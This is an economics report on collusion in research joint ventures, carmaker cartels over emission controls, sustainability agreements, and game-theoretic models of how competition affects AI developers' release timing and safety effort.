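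Users get more output when firms coordinate their research than when they coordinate their output. This holds for every combination of product and technology that Zhao considers, and the total of profits and consumer surplus is also higher. Firms that have to compete for customers pass on more of the savings from their research.

Zhao's more surprising result, that full collusion can be best even for users when products are similar, is much less robust. The model fixes γ at 1, which makes research very cheap. At s = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, where full collusion is best, the colluding firms do about 23 times as much research as competing firms. If γ is 2 instead, coordinated research gives users the most output and full collusion comes second. An authority would need to know the cost of research quite precisely before allowing a merger on these grounds.

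### Research ventures and price fixing

All the models of coordinated research assume that firms that plan research together do not also discuss prices. In the example, the firms have a considerable incentive to coordinate beyond research, because agreeing on output as well would raise each firm's profit by almost a quarter.

It is hard to test whether research partners fix prices, because successful price fixing is secret and firms also have good reasons to do research together. Sovinsky's 2022 article, *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, gets around this by using a change in American antitrust policy. In 1993 the Department of Justice made it easier for a company to report a cartel and escape prosecution. Amnesty became automatic if no investigation had begun and possible even if one had, and it now covered the company's directors and employees. Only the first company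 to come forward received full amnesty. In 1994 the department extended leniency to individuals who reported on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

The new policy made collusion riskier, since any partner might now report the others first, but it did not change the scientific benefits of joint research. If firms had joined ventures only for the research, the policy should not have affected how many joined. Sovinsky followed ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 and estimated how the probability that a firm would join one changed, controlling for the firm's size, finances and research spending, and for the other members.

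| Industry | Average fall in the probability of joining | Range across market definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | 41% | 21–90% |
| Telecommunications | 34% | 20–94% |
| Petroleum refining | 33% | 24–54% |

These percentages measure how much less willing firms became to join, not the share of ventures that fixed prices. An innocent firm might also have stayed away for fear that a partner would accuse it. The ranges are wide because the results depend on which firms count as competitors. In an earlier version of the paper, Sovinsky put the falls at 33%, 34% and 27%, so the direction is more reliable than the exact numbers.

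Two other legal changes in the 1990s affect the comparison. In 1993 Congress extended legal protection from research ventures to joint production. This should have encouraged firms to join, so the measured fall is more convincing. In telecommunications, a 1996 law let local operators start selling long-distance service. That could have changed the value of working with rivals for reasons unrelated to leniency, so the estimate for that industry is harder to interpret.

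Sovinsky also cites a study by Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts that took a different approach and found that direct competitors lost market share on average after joining a venture together. Firms that hold back sales to raise prices would lose share, but the partners might also already have been losing share before they joined.

Companies in the memory-chip cartel cooperated on both research and prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to price fixing and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron, which had also taken part, sought amnesty. The companies had worked together in several research ventures, including SEMATECH. This does not prove that they used the ventures to fix prices, since a handful of large chip makers would have had many other chances to talk.

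The risk is smaller when strong competitors remain outside the venture. Under guidelines issued in 2000, American antitrust authorities did not normally challenge a research venture if at least three comparable, independent efforts existed besides it. The authorities have since withdrawn those guidelines without replacing them, which ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) calls a harmful mistake. A venture that included every frontier developer would not have met that test unless other companies could do comparable work.

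### How much leaks between AI developers

Nobody has measured the spillover rate β for frontier AI, and it probably differs between safety and capability research. According to D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum, generic, early-stage research leaks more than the development of a particular product. Knowledge also spreads more easily when products are standardised, and firms inside an agreement learn more from each other than outsiders do. Integrating their laboratories could raise β to 1.

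A general method for testing whether a model deceives its users is generic in this sense. Once a developer has published it, rivals can apply it to their own models, so its β may be close to 1. Safety work such as filters fitted to one company's products, or attacks on a model that its developer keeps secret, leaks much less. Coordination should therefore raise effort most on methods that rivals can reuse. However, the result from Kamien and colleagues suggests that developers that only promise to share safety findings may each wait for the others to produce them.

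The figures on Anthropic's revenue and on open models from the first section allow a very rough guess at β for capability research. If an advance earns money evenly over six months and rivals can match it after four, they share the benefit for a third of the time, so β is about one third. Rivals catch up partly through their own research, which would make the true spillover smaller, but other leading developers may learn faster than the makers of open models, which would make it larger. With a β of one third, developers that coordinated capability research would do less of it, but the guess is too rough to rule out a β above one half, in which case they would do more.

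In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, less research is a loss to society because the only effect of research is to make products cheaper. Capability research may also endanger people who are neither developers nor users. In the example at β = 0.1, coordination reduces profits and consumer surplus by 4.9 in total and cuts the two firms' research by 2.68 units. If each unit of research did more than about 1.85 of harm to these outsiders, society would gain from the cut even though users lost. An agreement to do capability research jointly at β = 0.9 would increase the harm to outsiders, because it would speed up the dangerous work.

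Safety research fits the model less well. In the model, a firm always adopts a method that lowers its costs, but a developer can know about a safeguard and leave it out because it delays a release or makes the product less useful. A leaked safety technique may also help the developer that invented it. If an accident at one company damages trust in all of them, each gains when its rivals become safer, whereas in the model a firm loses customers when a rival's costs fall. Developers then have less reason to keep safety findings secret, unless customers choose between them on safety, which would make a better safeguard a competitive advantage.

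The model also adds the two firms' research together, so more work by one makes up for less by the other. Safety may not work this way. If the least careful developer releases an AI model that can help attackers shut down a hospital, the tests its rivals ran on their own models do not protect the patients. Joint research can make a safeguard available to every developer, but getting the least careful one to use it takes a safety standard or a law.

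## Carmakers that agreed not to compete on cleaner engines

A shared safety standard can be a minimum that every firm must meet or a maximum that no firm will exceed. Only a minimum makes the least careful firm do more. Authorities in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of agreeing to limit how well their cars controlled pollution, while they continued to compete on cars and prices.

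### The American smog case

In the late 1960s, exhaust fumes caused about 60% of American air pollution, and the federal government encouraged carmakers to develop pollution controls together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It argued that they had cooperated "to impede, rather than promote, pollution control", as Time's *Autos* put it.

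The government charged the carmakers with conspiring to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from outsiders, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The suit alleged that the carmakers had been preventing and delaying such devices since 1953, according to The Pop History Dig's *History of smog*.

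These charges cover every way a cleaner car could have reached buyers early. A company could have invented a device, bought one from an outside inventor, or fitted an existing one before its rivals did. Any of these would have shown regulators that the device worked, and regulators could then have required it of every carmaker. Each carmaker therefore had a reason to want the others to hold back too.

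A grand jury investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, and the government never proved its civil case because the companies settled without admitting liability. States, counties and cities tried to join the suit and block the settlement, because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped them claim triple damages. The court refused, but it let claimants apply for the grand jury's evidence. Fifteen states then asked the Supreme Court to hear their own complaint, in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). Without a trial, nobody established how much sooner Americans would have had cleaner cars if the companies had competed.

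The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, dated 29 October 1969. It barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A company that doesn't know what its rivals can build must consider that one of them may move first.

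### The size of an AdBlue tank

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Selective catalytic reduction can remove about 90% of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, from a separate tank. Injecting more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but empties the tank sooner.

On 25 June 2009, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, agreed on AdBlue tanks of 8 to 10 litres and a range of about 10,000 km between refills, according to *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, a summary of the case by the law firm Portolano Cavallo. This limited the dose, because a 10-litre tank that has to last 10,000 km allows an average of one litre per 1,000 km. A company that wanted to inject twice as much would have needed a 20-litre tank or a refill every 5,000 km. In 2011 the companies agreed on smaller tanks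 and shorter ranges. They also told each other how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, objected that the carmakers had agreed not to do better than the law required. It did not accuse them of exceeding the legal emission limits through this agreement. In a letter on 8 July 2021, the day of the decision, its competition department said the conduct could restrict competition over "NOx-cleaning beyond regulatory requirements", hold back technical development and limit customers' choice (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021). Firms can compete to exceed a legal minimum, and carmakers did use environmental performance in their advertising. The companies' internal documents also showed that they thought refilling mattered to customers.

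The Commission treated the agreement as an infringement "by object", so it did not have to measure the effect on air quality, which is uncertain. In BMW's statement, *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, Rebstock maintains that the talks never influenced the company's products. BMW fitted tanks well above the agreed sizes, often two to a car, and says the Commission's decision recognised this. If so, the ceiling did not hold BMW back. But BMW had an obvious interest in playing down the agreement, and its statement gives little information about what Daimler and Volkswagen would otherwise have built.

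The fines totalled €875,189,000. Volkswagen owed about €502 million and BMW the rest, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. The Commission had never punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It took off another 10% because the companies settled, and Volkswagen received a 45% reduction for helping with the investigation. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel, which saved it about €727 million. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Commission dropped a second charge, over particle filters for petrol cars, because it considered the evidence insufficient.

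The letter also lists cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department accepted it |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each company programmed the dosing for its own models. |
| Focused joint work on liquid systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies. |
| Standardised the filler neck and discussed AdBlue quality standards | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent effect on cleaning. |
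| Wrote specifications for some parts | The specifications set minimum quality, and each company could demand more. |
| Discussed refill warnings | Customers did not seem to choose cars by their warnings, and common ones made switching easier. |
| Discussed a refill network | Drivers needed one, and the companies could share demand data only in anonymous, aggregate form. |
| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | They could use it to influence legislation but not to coordinate their conduct in the market. |

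The parts specifications set a minimum standard. Every carmaker used the same filler neck, but that had no apparent effect on how well a car cleaned its exhaust. The department was more permissive about lobbying than the American consent decree, which had banned carmakers from taking joint positions before regulators.

### Why coordinating on sustainability can reduce it

Companies can have a reason to agree on doing less even when their customers will pay for a cleaner product. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production*, model two firms that first invest in sustainability and then choose how much to produce. In the notation of the previous section, firm 1's price is

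p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − sq₂.

Here v₁ is the extra amount customers will pay because firm 1's product is more sustainable, q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs, and s measures how similar the products are, from 0 to 1. Each unit costs c to make, and the investment costs γv₁²/2.

If the firms compete on output, one more unit of v₁ raises firm 1's output by 2/(4 − s²) and lowers firm 2's by s/(4 − s²). A firm that invests on its own ignores its rival's loss and keeps investing until 4q/(4 − s²) = γv. Firms that choose their investments jointly subtract that loss and stop at 2q(2 − s)/(4 − s²) = γv. At s = 0.5, this makes each unit of investment worth a quarter less to them. The resulting levels are

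competing: v = 4(a − c) / [γ(2 − s)(2 + s)² − 4]

coordinating investment: v = 2(a − c) / [γ(2 + s)² − 2].

Schinkel and Spiegel also solve the model for firms that coordinate only output and for firms that coordinate both choices. The table uses a − c = 10, s = 0.5 and γ = 3.

| | Compete on both | Coordinate investment only | Coordinate output only | Coordinate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in sustainability per firm (v) | 1.66 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
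| Output per firm | 4.66 | 4.48 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| Price minus production cost | 4.66 | 4.48 | 6.00 | 5.63 |
| Profit per firm | 17.6 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Consumer surplus | 32.6 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 21.1 |

Firms that coordinate their investment in sustainability cut it by 28%, while firms that coordinate output raise it by 21%. Under an output agreement, the firm with the more attractive product gets a larger share of the agreed sales and earns a higher margin on each one, so firms compete harder on sustainability. Norway's cement producers similarly built kilns to earn larger quotas. Customers in this example are still worse off, because the price rises by more than the extra sustainability is worth to them.

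Schinkel and Spiegel conclude that competition authorities have it backwards when they consider allowing joint sustainability standards but not agreements on price or output. But a follow-up, *Production agreements, sustainability investments, and consumer welfare* (Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, 2022), shows that whenever an output agreement would benefit customers, it would lower the firms' profits. When γ is 0.8 instead of 3, for example, investment is cheap, and an output agreement raises consumer surplus from 110 to 119. But the firms spend so much to outdo each other that each one's profit falls from 21.2 to 7.4, so they would not sign it. The follow-up also cites a result that output agreements among more than two firms always harm customers.

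These models include only what buyers will pay for, but nitrogen oxides also harm people who did not buy the car. The Commission's draft guidelines of March 2022, quoted in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Should European competition law only care about clean air for Europeans* (2022), accept that cooperation may be necessary when the benefits go to a larger group than the buyers. The consultancy Oxera's *When to give the green light to green agreements* (2021) adds that a firm acting alone may be at a disadvantage. In 2018 the supermarket chain Lidl tried to sell only Fairtrade bananas in Germany and Switzerland. Its competitors did not follow, too few shoppers cared, and Lidl brought the cheaper bananas back.

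In *Sustainability agreements and antitrust*, a published reply to the lawyer Maurits Dolmans, Schinkel (2021) argues that coordination also reduces the benefits to outsiders. If carmakers agree to invest less in clean engines, the people who breathe the fumes lose along with the buyers. This is convincing where customers would have paid for the investment. It is less convincing for Lidl's bananas, because shoppers' demand was too weak to sustain the investment even without an agreement, so an agreement couldn't reduce it. But in that case, firms in the model also have no profit motive to agree to do more, so the motive has to come from somewhere else, such as a public campaign or the threat of a law.

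### When firms would choose a floor

In the example, two competing firms each invest 1.66. An agreed minimum of 1.5 would change nothing. A minimum of 1.8 would raise consumer surplus to 33.4 but lower each firm's profit from 17.6 to 17.4, so the firms would not adopt it voluntarily. A maximum of 1.19 would raise each firm's profit to 17.9, so the firms would choose it if they wrote their own standard.

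Spillovers can reverse this. Buyers who hear that carmakers are cleaning up their engines may not know which company did the work, so one firm's investment also makes its rival's cars more attractive. Coordination raises investment when the spillover β is above s/2. This threshold is 0.25 in the example and 0.5 for identical products, as in the previous section. Above the threshold, both firms gain from a higher common level of investment, and a minimum stops either from investing less than its share.

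European authorities have accepted some agreements between competitors on minimum standards and rejected others. Schinkel and Spiegel recount that in 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling energy-inefficient models. Buyers saved electricity and water, and the makers still competed on price, washing performance and brand. The Dutch competition authority rejected a plan by supermarkets to sell only chicken from birds kept in better conditions. It found that shoppers would pay something extra for this, but too little for the change to leave them better off on balance.

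The Dutch authority also objected when energy companies agreed to close five coal plants. The closures would have raised electricity prices, while other polluters would have bought the plants' unused carbon allowances and cancelled out much of the benefit. A shared minimum standard can therefore cost users more than it is worth to them, or shift the harmful activity to firms outside the agreement.

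### A safety threshold and a release date for AI

A shared AI safety threshold is a minimum if a developer may still test for longer, add stronger safeguards or hold back a model that has passed. It becomes a maximum if the developers also agree not to go further, or not to advertise that they have. In a similar case in Britain, ten carmakers admitted agreeing not to compete when advertising how much of a car customers could recycle, according to the CMA's press release *Car industry settles competition law case*. If Amodei is right that responsible practices attract recruits, developers that agreed not to publicise them would have less reason to adopt them.

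Even without such a promise, sharing information could turn a minimum safety threshold into a maximum. A developer that knows no rival plans to exceed the threshold can stop there too, without fear of losing customers to a safer model. Developers could share testing methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour without revealing how far they plan to exceed the threshold with their next models. If they needed to pool commercial data, they could anonymise and aggregate it, as the Commission's department required for the AdBlue refill network.

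Whether developers would choose a demanding standard themselves depends partly on how customers react to safety. If customers mainly move to the safer developer, the model predicts a weak standard, because developers would save money by no longer competing on safety. They have more reason to want a high standard if one company's accident damages trust in all of them. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

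A rule that nobody may release a model before 1 March sets a minimum wait for developers. It also limits how early users can have the model, and antitrust law may treat it as an output restraint. The rule delays a developer that finished careful testing in January as much as one that skipped testing. The public gains only if developers use the extra time to make their models safer, or if others use it to prepare, for instance by fixing software that a new model could attack.

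If the developers instead all agreed to release on 1 March, the agreement would also put pressure on a company that needed until May. An agreement that nobody would introduce a new safeguard before a certain date would be worse, because it would repeat what the American government accused the carmakers of doing. A rule that ties release to passing a test avoids all three problems, provided developers may do more than the test requires. Users could still switch to a developer that had not signed, so some of the risk could move outside the agreement, as pollution would have done after the Dutch coal closures.

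## Models of how competition affects release dates and safety effort

A common release date or safety threshold is worth agreeing on only if developers would otherwise release too early or test too little. Most formal models of AI competition predict that they would. Adding competitors makes the problem worse in some models but not in others.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where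 e is the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The extra risk matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en.

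With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose caution counts, so each is less cautious.

How much safety teams choose depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to catch up. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it chooses. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses s = Δ/e, the level at which the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. The table applies the formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1.

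| What the teams know | Probability of disaster, two teams | Probability of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, with each team knowing only its own capability, the probability of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

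Developers that inspect each other to enforce an agreement also learn how close the race is. In this model, that knowledge would make the race more dangerous if the agreement failed. But the model's teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to what they see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms respond and finds that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.

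### When to release a model

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, an unreviewed paper that describes itself as preliminary, models the release date directly. Two firms start work at the same time. Quality q(t) rises with development time t, but ever more slowly. Users value a model at v(q), and it does harm h(q) to outsiders, which falls as quality improves. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. If they release together, each gets half. A firm earns

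profit = e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × market share,

where r is the rate at which it discounts later income.

A firm without a rival delays release until date tM, when improvements in quality raise its product's value no faster than the discount rate r, so that v′(q)q′(t)/v(q) = r. Two firms choosing their release dates jointly would also choose tM, because it maximises the total payoff they divide.

When they compete, each wants to release just before the other. This pushes the first release forward in time, but not all the way to the start, because a very early model is so poor that following pays better than leading. A follower has nobody left to beat and waits until tM. The first release therefore comes at the date t* when leading and following are worth the same:

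α × e^(−rt*) × v(q(t*)) = (1 − α) × e^(−rtM) × v(q(tM)).

Society also counts the harm, with a weight of λ. Its best date, t**, satisfies

[v′(q)/2 − λh′(q)] × q′(t) = r × [v(q)/2 − λh(q)].

Extra quality reduces harm, so society has a reason to wait that the firms lack. Qi's example uses q = 1 − e^(−t), v = q, h = (1 − q)², α = 0.7, r = 0.1 and λ = 1. The units of time are arbitrary.

| | Release date | Share of the highest possible quality |
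|---|---|---|
| First release under competition (t*) | 0.38 | 32% |
| Best date for the two firms jointly (tM) | 2.40 | 91% |
| Best date for society (t**) | 2.64 | 93% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from rivalry and very little from the firms' neglect of outsiders. An agreement to wait until 2.40 would serve society almost as well as the best date. But that depends on λ. If harm weighs a hundred times as much, society's best date moves to 4.26, and two releases at 2.40 do more harm than good.

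### What survives a check of the algebra

Qi concludes that both firms release at t*, but the paper's own first lemma rules this out. Two firms that release together at 0.38 earn 0.153 each, and either could earn 0.215 by releasing slightly earlier or by waiting until 2.40. The equations instead imply that one firm releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. Both dates are still earlier than is best for society, so Qi's main conclusion holds. However, the corrected model predicts releases far apart, which contradicts Qi's prediction that they will cluster. The paper cites four frontier models that appeared between 12 and 24 November 2025 as the most striking confirmation of that prediction.

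The correction also changes the value of the remedies. The next table uses Qi's formula for social value, which weights the two models equally.

| Remedy | Social value according to Qi | Corrected dates | Corrected social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.59 | 0.38 and 2.40 | 0.06 |
| Minimum quality standard | 0.71 | both 2.64 | 0.71 |
| Binding joint commitment | 0.70 | both 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Tax based on harm | 0.11 | 0.78 and 2.54 | 0.41 |
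| Compulsory wait of 0.19 after announcement | −1.14 | 0.58 and 2.59 | 0.06 |

A minimum standard works because a firm gains nothing by having its product ready before it is allowed to release it. The regulator must be able to measure quality and must know what level to require. Qi states that the best standard rises with the first mover's advantage, but that advantage (α) does not appear in the condition that determines the best standard (t**), and according to the paper's appendix it has no effect.

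A joint commitment does almost as well in this example if it is binding. A firm that broke it just before 2.40 would earn 0.50 instead of 0.36. Qi assumes that a breach would be punished, but the game has no later round in which a rival could punish it, so the proof rules out early release by assumption.

The tax makes a poor model less profitable but does not change the reward for releasing first. Qi also sets the tax too low, because the formula multiplies it by market share. A firm with half the market therefore pays for only half the harm its model causes. Doubling the tax would move a lone firm's release date to 2.64.

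A compulsory wait between announcing a model and releasing it does not lower quality in Qi's analysis, although Qi claims it does. Qi argues that because development stops at the announcement, firms announce earlier to make up for the wait. But the wait reduces the leader's and the follower's income by the same factor, which cancels out of the equation for t*. Firms therefore announce when they would otherwise have released, and the same models arrive later. If firms could keep working during a short wait, they would announce sooner and release the same models on the original date. Any benefit has to come from what other people do during the wait, such as repairing software, which Qi's analysis leaves out.

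More competition also brings earlier releases in Qi's model. Adding a third firm moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.17. This happens because Qi fixes the leader's market share at 70% regardless of the number of rivals, so the ratio of the leader's share to each follower's rises from 2.3 to 4.7. If the ratio stayed at 2.3, the date would not change. The warning that antitrust policy may undermine safety therefore depends on an assumption about market shares that the paper doesn't support with data.

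Two other assumptions in Qi's model matter for AI. The first is that better systems do less harm, whereas a real system may become more dangerous as its hacking skills improve. The second is that firms charge users the most they would pay, so users never gain or lose.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes users in its model and finds that competition can also make firms too slow to release. Two firms decide whether to release now or test first. A release shows whether the model is safe, and because the firms use similar technology, the rival also learns something about its own model. When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, the firms race. At a higher risk, each may hold back in the hope that the other will release first and reveal whether the technology is safe, even when their joint profit would be highest if both released. At a still higher risk,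 neither releases early, whether or not they coordinate. The analysis assumes that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe model by withdrawing it, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

In the same model, firms' joint interests match society's when the firms bear the same share of the harm as they keep of the benefit. If users gain twice as much as the firms earn, the firms keep a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. Liability on these terms would give developers a reason to agree on a release date that is good for society, but each would still be tempted to release first.

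### The number of competitors and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Like Armstrong's teams, the firms decide once and for all, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

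When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a disaster costs every firm 30, and the risk of disaster is 30%. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, while losing to an equally careless rival is worth −0.3 × 30 = −9. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same behaviour in a model of investment timing and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

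A publicly supported project that puts safety first can change this calculation. If the project carries a 5% risk, losing to it is worth −1.5 to a firm, which is better than winning with a 30% risk. The firm then has a reason to let the project win or to make its own work safer. But the project also adds a competitor and could bring AGI closer, so it has to be much more careful than the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project raises welfare only in some circumstances.

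More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can also make AGI safer because each firm can work on both safety and speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. Above the critical number of firms, more resources increase the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore help in an industry with many firms but do harm in one with few.

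If a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, by contrast, one developer's decision to wait gave the other no reason to wait.

The claim that more competitors mean more danger is less settled than these models' agreement suggests, because *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) earlier reached the opposite result. In its model, players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which none of them survives. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, so an agreement that left that player out would achieve little.

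### A joint delay of three months

None of these models gives separate results for developers, users and outsiders when rivals delay a release but still compete on price. A numerical example can show the effect on each group. In this example, two developers have finished models that will be obsolete in 12 months. Each month on the market, the models earn each developer 10 and give users a total surplus of 30. If both developers release now, the probability of a serious accident is 10%. An accident would cost each developer 300, users 200 and outsiders 2,000.

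The developers consider testing for three more months, which would reduce the probability to 4% and improve the models by a proportion g. They would then sell for nine months instead of 12. If profit and surplus both rise by g, the changes are

each developer: 10 × [9(1 + g) − 12] + 0.06 × 300 = 90g − 12

users: 30 × [9(1 + g) − 12] + 0.06 × 200 = 270g − 78

outsiders: 0.06 × 2,000 = 120.

Developers gain if quality improves by more than 13%, but users gain only if it improves by more than 29%. Users need the larger improvement because they lose more from waiting and less from an accident. In the last row of the table, price competition passes the whole value of the improvement to users.

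| Improvement in quality | Each developer | Users | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | −78 | +120 | +18 |
| 20% | +6 | −24 | +120 | +108 |
| 40% | +24 | +30 | +120 | +198 |
| 40%, all passed to users | −12 | +102 | +120 | +198 |

At 20%, the developers would agree to a delay that makes their users worse off. In the last row, users would welcome the delay, but the developers would refuse it unless they also agreed on prices. With no improvement, neither developers nor users would choose the delay, though its benefit to outsiders still makes it worthwhile.

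A longer delay is not necessarily better. If a six-month delay raised quality by 50% and cut the chance of an accident to 3%, each developer would lose 9 and users would lose 76 compared with releasing now. Outsiders would gain 140, only 20 more than from the three-month delay.

A third company that has not joined the agreement could release a model during the three months and permanently take some of the two developers' customers. With an improvement of 40%, the developers' gain disappears if the company takes 19% of those customers. If its model is also untested and brings the probability of an accident back to 10%, the gain disappears at 5%. If a company with such a model took 20%, each developer would lose 19 and outsiders would gain nothing. Users would still gain 14 if the new model were as good as the two developers' models had been before the delay.

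A member that broke the agreement would be in much the same position as the third company. It earns 114 after expected accident costs if it waits. If it releases at once, the probability of an accident returns to 10%, and it earns 90 plus 12 for every tenth of its rival's customers that it wins. Breaking the agreement is therefore more profitable if the member wins more than a fifth of those customers, and in Qi's example the first mover wins two fifths.

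## A model of two developers that can slow down or race

The example of a three-month delay ends before the second developer can respond to a broken agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that choose their speed at every moment and can observe and react to each other. They ask when profit-maximising firms would slow down together without a government forcing them to. The answer depends on the risk of disaster, how fast safety work advances, and how much each developer loses when its rival gets ahead.

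### Speed, safety and profit

Each developer chooses a speed between 0 and 1. If time is measured in years, a developer at speed 1 gains one unit of capability a year. In the model, development has no direct cost, so slowing down saves no money. This is roughly true for companies with fixed computing contracts.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions are ready for. It rises at a constant rate g, which is also between 0 and 1. Risk depends on D, the distance by which the more capable developer exceeds the threshold. At or below the threshold there is no risk. Above it, a disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ that stays the same or rises as D grows. A hazard rate of 0.10 means roughly a 10% chance of disaster in the coming year. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. If developers pause above the threshold, their existing models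 remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

Until a disaster happens, a developer with capability A and a rival with capability B earns

profit per year = exp(αA − βB).

Each developer's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. (β measures rivalry here, whereas in the earlier research models it stood for knowledge leaking to rivals.) When both advance by one unit, each developer's profit grows at rate α − β. Both discount future profit at a rate r above α − β.

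### When both would gain from slowing down

Suppose both developers are exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, each advances at speed g, stays on the threshold and faces no risk. Profit grows at g(α − β) and is discounted at r, so for each unit of current annual profit, pacing is worth

1 / [r − g(α − β)].

If they race at speed 1, profit grows at the full α − β, but both developers rise above the threshold at once. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt), which reduces the value of future profit just as extra discounting would. Racing is worth

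1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ, the hazard that both developers avoid by slowing down, is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up. The table uses r = 0.15, α − β = 0.10 and g = 0.5, so the threshold is λ = 0.05.

| Hazard per year | Value to each if both pace | Value to each if both race | Chance of disaster within ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
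| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 39% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | 86% |

If the hazard grows as the developers move further above the threshold, the same comparison works with the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. With the numbers above, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 0.02 with each year of racing has an effective hazard of just under 0.10. More patient developers give more weight to the dangerous later years, so their effective hazard is higher.

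### Why a joint preference is not enough

At a hazard of 0.10, both developers would rather both slow down than both race. But each controls only its own speed, and what it gains by slowing down depends on how the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for plans that form an equilibrium from any starting position. They begin with plans that depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on past actions.

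Under the racing plan, a developer always works at speed 1. The pacing plan has to cover more situations.

| Position | What a developer does under the pacing plan |
|---|---|
| Level with its rival, below the threshold | Races up to the threshold |
| Level, on the threshold | Advances at speed g |
| Level, moderately far above | Pauses until safety catches up, then advances at speed g |
| Level, very far above | Races forever |
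| Behind its rival | Races to catch up |
| Ahead of its rival | Slows down at once, races for a while and then slows down, or races forever, whichever pays best |

Two developers can therefore wait too long to slow down. In the example, with a hazard of 0.10, this happens after about 3.2 years of racing from the threshold. Safety would then take another 3.2 years to catch up during a pause, with flat profits and a 28% chance of disaster in the meantime. Both developers would earn more by continuing to race, even though racing forever at that hazard makes an eventual disaster certain.

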